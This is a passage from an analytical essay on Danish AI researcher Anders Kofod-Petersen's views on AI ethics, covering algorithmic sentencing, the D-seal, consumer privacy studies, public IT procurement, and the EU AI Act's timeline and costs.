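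That reply seems too strict. Suppose two people commit burglary in the same circumstances, and one gets twice the sentence because a different judge was on duty. Under most theories of punishment, removing that difference would be an improvement, and a program could do it even if nobody had decided the right sentence for burglary. Kofod-Petersen's argument works well for faults of this kind, but it doesn't establish whether everyone's sentence should match the lenient judge's or the harsh one's. A program that gave every burglar the same excessive sentence would still be consistent.

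The Leiden Law Blog raises a different objection to his rule that it shouldn't matter who decides. A sentence also carries a moral message to the offender, the victim and society, and a human judge can deliver it as one moral agent to another. Kofod-Petersen can hardly reply that a machine could do this as well, because his argument starts from the claim that AI is amoral. He could instead have the software propose a sentence and a judge explain and take responsibility for it. He did not say in the interview whether he wanted software to replace judges or advise them, but the objection is a good reason to prefer software that advises.

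### Decisions by Danish authorities

Kofod-Petersen is not known to have commented publicly on any particular algorithm used by a Danish authority, but he was close to work on the subject. Danish Standards' webinar programme, *Webinar om kommende retningslinjer for kunstig intelligens* ("Webinar on forthcoming guidelines for AI"), lists him as chair of Denmark's national standards committee for AI. The Alexandra Institute also helped develop a checklist for authorities that use AI in decisions about citizens, published as part of Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

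Parts of the checklist fit his views closely, though it is not a statement of them. An authority should consider solutions without AI, and weigh the risks of not using a system as well as the risks of using it. It should also explain why human involvement is "necessary, unnecessary, or undesirable", so it should not assume that such involvement improves a decision. Citizens and caseworkers should be able to understand a decision, challenge it and have it reversed if they wish.

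Some Danish politicians disagreed with that approach. In the 2018 Microsoft report, Jan Rytkjær Callesen, then the Danish People's Party's IT spokesman, said that when a decision is about people, people should make it, not a machine. Janus Sandsgaard of the Danish Chamber of Commerce took a middle position. He said that a machine trained on building permits will become good at building permits, but that this does not mean an authority should hand it cases about taking children from their parents.

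Kofod-Petersen's rule is compatible with Sandsgaard's caution, since a program's success with permits isn't evidence that it can handle cases involving children. But under the rule, a council that wanted evidence of how often a program would wrongly remove a child would also have to find out how often its caseworkers make that mistake now.

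## Does he want law, customers or better buyers to keep AI in check?

In 2020 Kofod-Petersen hoped that customers would be the main check on AI, by choosing firms that handle data well. He also wanted buyers to understand what they are buying, and he accepted some regulation without saying what it should cover. There is little evidence that customers will choose firms for how they handle data. His advice to buyers holds up much better, and the EU has since written much of the same advice into law.

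### Customers before regulation

When Response-ability.tech asked what commercial reason companies had to develop AI ethically, he said "there isn't a sustainable business model for doing things the proper way". He called it the sad truth that the only sustainable model at the time was for doing things improperly.

He thought consumers' growing concern about data might offer a way out. A firm that could say it treated people's data sensibly might gain an edge, perhaps especially in the EU, where a lot of work was going on under labels such as "trustworthy" AI. He thought a few firms were getting close to this. He generally preferred this approach to regulation, which he found "far too difficult" and saw as "saying that we lost it", but he still thought there was room for some regulation.

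He expected the change to be slow because people don't realise that they pay for free services with their data. He suggested teaching them that data is a currency, and said a quick way to work out the exchange rate was to divide Facebook's value by its number of users. At the end of 2019, investors valued the company at about $585 billion and about 2.5 billion people used it each month, so each user was worth about $234.

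That is a good way to show that the service isn't free, but it's a poor estimate of what anyone's data is worth. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, and Facebook earned more than ten times as much from a user in the US or Canada as from one in Asia. A user also couldn't demand $234 for staying, because losing one person would barely affect Facebook.

The largest technology companies are a problem for his argument here. He wanted to keep their power out of the debate about AI, and Ekspertgruppen om dataetik, a Danish government expert group on data ethics, made a similar choice. It counted the tech giants' dominance as part of the wider debate but concentrated on how ordinary firms should use data.

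The separation makes sense for assigning blame, but customers can only reward a better firm if they can switch to one. In the 2018 Microsoft report, two-thirds of respondents worried that a few large global companies would dominate the AI market. It also cited a rise in purchases of AI start-ups from 22 in 2013 to 115 in 2017, driven by a handful of large companies. If bad policy created the monopolies, as he thought, the obvious remedy is better policy, such as stricter competition law. That would also be regulation, though he could reply that having to regulate is what he meant by having lost.

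### Do customers pay for better behaviour?

Denmark has tried something very close to what he hoped for. The D-seal is a voluntary label for companies that meet requirements on IT security and responsible use of data. The government's expert group had recommended a data ethics seal in *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018). A year later, the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* described the idea in much the same terms as Kofod-Petersen, saying it would help consumers choose responsible companies and give companies something to advertise.

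The ministry expected the voluntary scheme to launch in the first half of 2020, but it too was late, launching on 22 September 2021. More than 50 companies were then going through certification in the DKK 18 million programme, according to Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech*. This was a small start in a country with several hundred thousand companies. The seal still existed in April 2026, when SecureFirst's *What is the D-mark?* described it as a way to reassure customers, business partners and authorities.

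We can't tell from the number of certificates whether customers prefer certified companies. One of the first holders was Vissevasse, a small firm that sells posters and notebooks online. The benefits reported in DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* were real, but they were stronger security processes and a reminder of how valuable data is, rather than extra sales.

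In Rambøll's *Danske virksomheders arbejde med dataetik* ("Danish companies' work with data ethics"), just under half of the firms saw data ethics as a business opportunity because it could make customers more satisfied. A third saw an advantage in being ahead of future regulation, so part of the business case for behaving well depended on firms expecting a law.

In a more direct test, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch (2012, *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*) let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost everyone who bought a DVD chose it. When the prices were the same, buyers split about evenly, so the shop that asked for less gained no advantage.

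Janice Tsai and colleagues (2011) got a more encouraging result in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*. They showed shoppers a privacy rating next to each shop in the search results. Some were willing to pay roughly 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to buy from a shop with a good rating.

The difference suggests that a clear label helps, which favours the D-seal. But a premium of about 4% will change a firm's behaviour only if the firm earns less than that from using the data carelessly. These were also easy tests of Kofod-Petersen's theory, because the shoppers were handing over their own data and could pick another shop.

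### Better buyers

His practical advice didn't depend on customers caring about ethics. He thought that doing things properly was mostly a matter of competence, and compared AI developers to carpenters, who can be good or bad at their job. He thought there were too few good developers, and pointed out that it takes 25 years to produce someone with a master's in computer science. He saw "a huge issue in competence" among buyers as well.

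He recommended that they go back to the scientific method and ask what they are trying to do, whether they know what it requires, and whether they have a proper way to test the result and its robustness. Robustness here means how well the system works in conditions it wasn't built for.

An invented example shows why the testing question matters. A council wants to find the 200 benefit cheats among its 10,000 recipients, and a vendor offers it a program that is 95% accurate for both cheats and honest people. The program catches 190 cheats but also flags 490 honest people, so nearly three out of four flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. A council that has decided what it wants, for instance that at least half the flags must be right, will turn the vendor's program down, but one that asks only about accuracy may well buy it.

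Buyers need to keep testing a program after they buy it, because of the drift he warned about. For example, closing branches could make a bank's program worse at predicting which customers will leave, and the bank will only find out if it keeps comparing the predictions with who actually leaves.

He was scathing about how the Danish public sector buys IT. As he described it, an authority spends two years writing requirements, which are obsolete by the time it finishes. The supplier then spends two years building a system that also becomes obsolete, and the authority gets a bill with "far too many zeros" for something that doesn't work. He thought the process and the mix of people could have been better, but that things were slowly improving.

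He did not name a system, but one Danish failure was EFI, the tax authority's automatic debt-collection system. It went into use in 2013, years late, and the government shut it down in 2015 after finding that it had collected debts unlawfully.

Public authorities could also give AI suppliers the market incentive that consumers don't, by refusing to buy untested systems. In the Microsoft report, the consultant Hanne Shapiro suggested that the state set requirements for suppliers when it invests in AI for critical infrastructure such as energy or finance. The expert group on data ethics also wanted public purchasers to take data ethics into account.

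This risks adding another hundred pages to requirements that already take two years to write. It would be better to require a few results, such as a maximum rate of false accusations, and to test for them on the authority's old cases before paying the full price.

### The EU AI Act

Kofod-Petersen has made no known public statement about the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI.

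For high-risk uses, the Act requires much of what he told buyers to ask for. Providers must test a system against measures they have defined in advance, make it suitably accurate and robust, and monitor how it performs once customers are using it, which is a check for drift. It is unclear whether firms will do this work without being forced to.

The duties start at different times. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them in *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning om ændring af forordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI.

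| Duties | Start date in the 2024 law | Commission's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Same date |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025 | Same date |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Same date |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
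| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The first three rows therefore apply in late 2026. The fourth is less certain. The Commission has proposed postponing it, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree, so the proposal alone doesn't delay the rules for employers, banks and courts. Anyone planning to use such a system would need to check the Act as amended, because neither column is reliable on its own.

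In Denmark, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) supplements the Act and was in force in July 2026. It names the national authorities and sets penalties, according to the legal summary *EU AI Act implementation*. The bill divided supervision among the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration, according to the law firm Horten's *New bill on designation of national competent authorities*. For the banned uses, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger incentive than 60 cents on a $15 purchase.

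### People who are not the customer

Kofod-Petersen's preference for customers over law leaves a serious gap, because the people an AI system harms are often not the ones who pay for it. When an employer buys a program to sort job applications, an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects can't choose a different program, and probably never finds out what happened. The same goes for the defendants whom COMPAS scored and the debtors in EFI.

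Strategisk Dataetisk Forum's *Dataetik der virker* ("Data ethics that works"), a white paper from a Danish employers' organisation and the finance workers' union, looks at what companies owe their employees and society as well as their customers. The EU makes the case for law on similar grounds. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Kommissionens Q&A om AI-forordningen*, the AI Act is meant to counter threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, which people have whether or not they are anyone's customers. Lisbeth Bech Poulsen, then IT spokeswoman for the Socialist People's Party, said in the Microsoft report that removing all the law in an area will always make things easier for someone, but that the law also protects citizens, for example from needless surveillance.

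Good applicants rejected by a hiring program would benefit from better buyers only if those buyers cared about them. An employer who gets good staff from the program has little reason to count the good applicants it turned away.

### The cost and delay of the law

His claim that regulation is too difficult has held up better than his hope that customers would keep AI in check. His view of regulation was common in Denmark at the time. Only three of the 23 people Microsoft interviewed named the lack of a legal framework for AI as a concern. Mette Reissmann, a Social Democratic member of parliament, said that lawmakers could never compete with digital development.

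The history of the AI Act looks a lot like his account of public purchasing. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to Folketinget's *Forslag til forordning om kunstig intelligens* (2021). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. In January 2024, *Forordning om kunstig intelligens* (2024), from the municipalities' association KL, said the result preserved the original risk-based approach but extended it. Less than two years later, before most of the high-risk duties had started, the Commission proposed changing the law again. If those duties begin in December 2027, they will start more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

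In its *Food for Thought Seminar*, CLAIR, the University of Southern Denmark's centre for law and AI, points out that the Act relies on many further legal acts, standards and guidelines, and interacts with more than ten other EU laws. A small company can hardly work this out without a lawyer. Standards bodies, including national committees like the one Kofod-Petersen chaired, have to supply some of the missing detail.

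The cost is harder to estimate, and *From Brussels to the world* (Chen, 2024) reported considerable debate about it. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate, and the cost would be a greater burden for a firm selling only a few copies of a system than for a large firm. But part of the money pays for testing that, on Kofod-Petersen's advice, a competent buyer should have demanded anyway.
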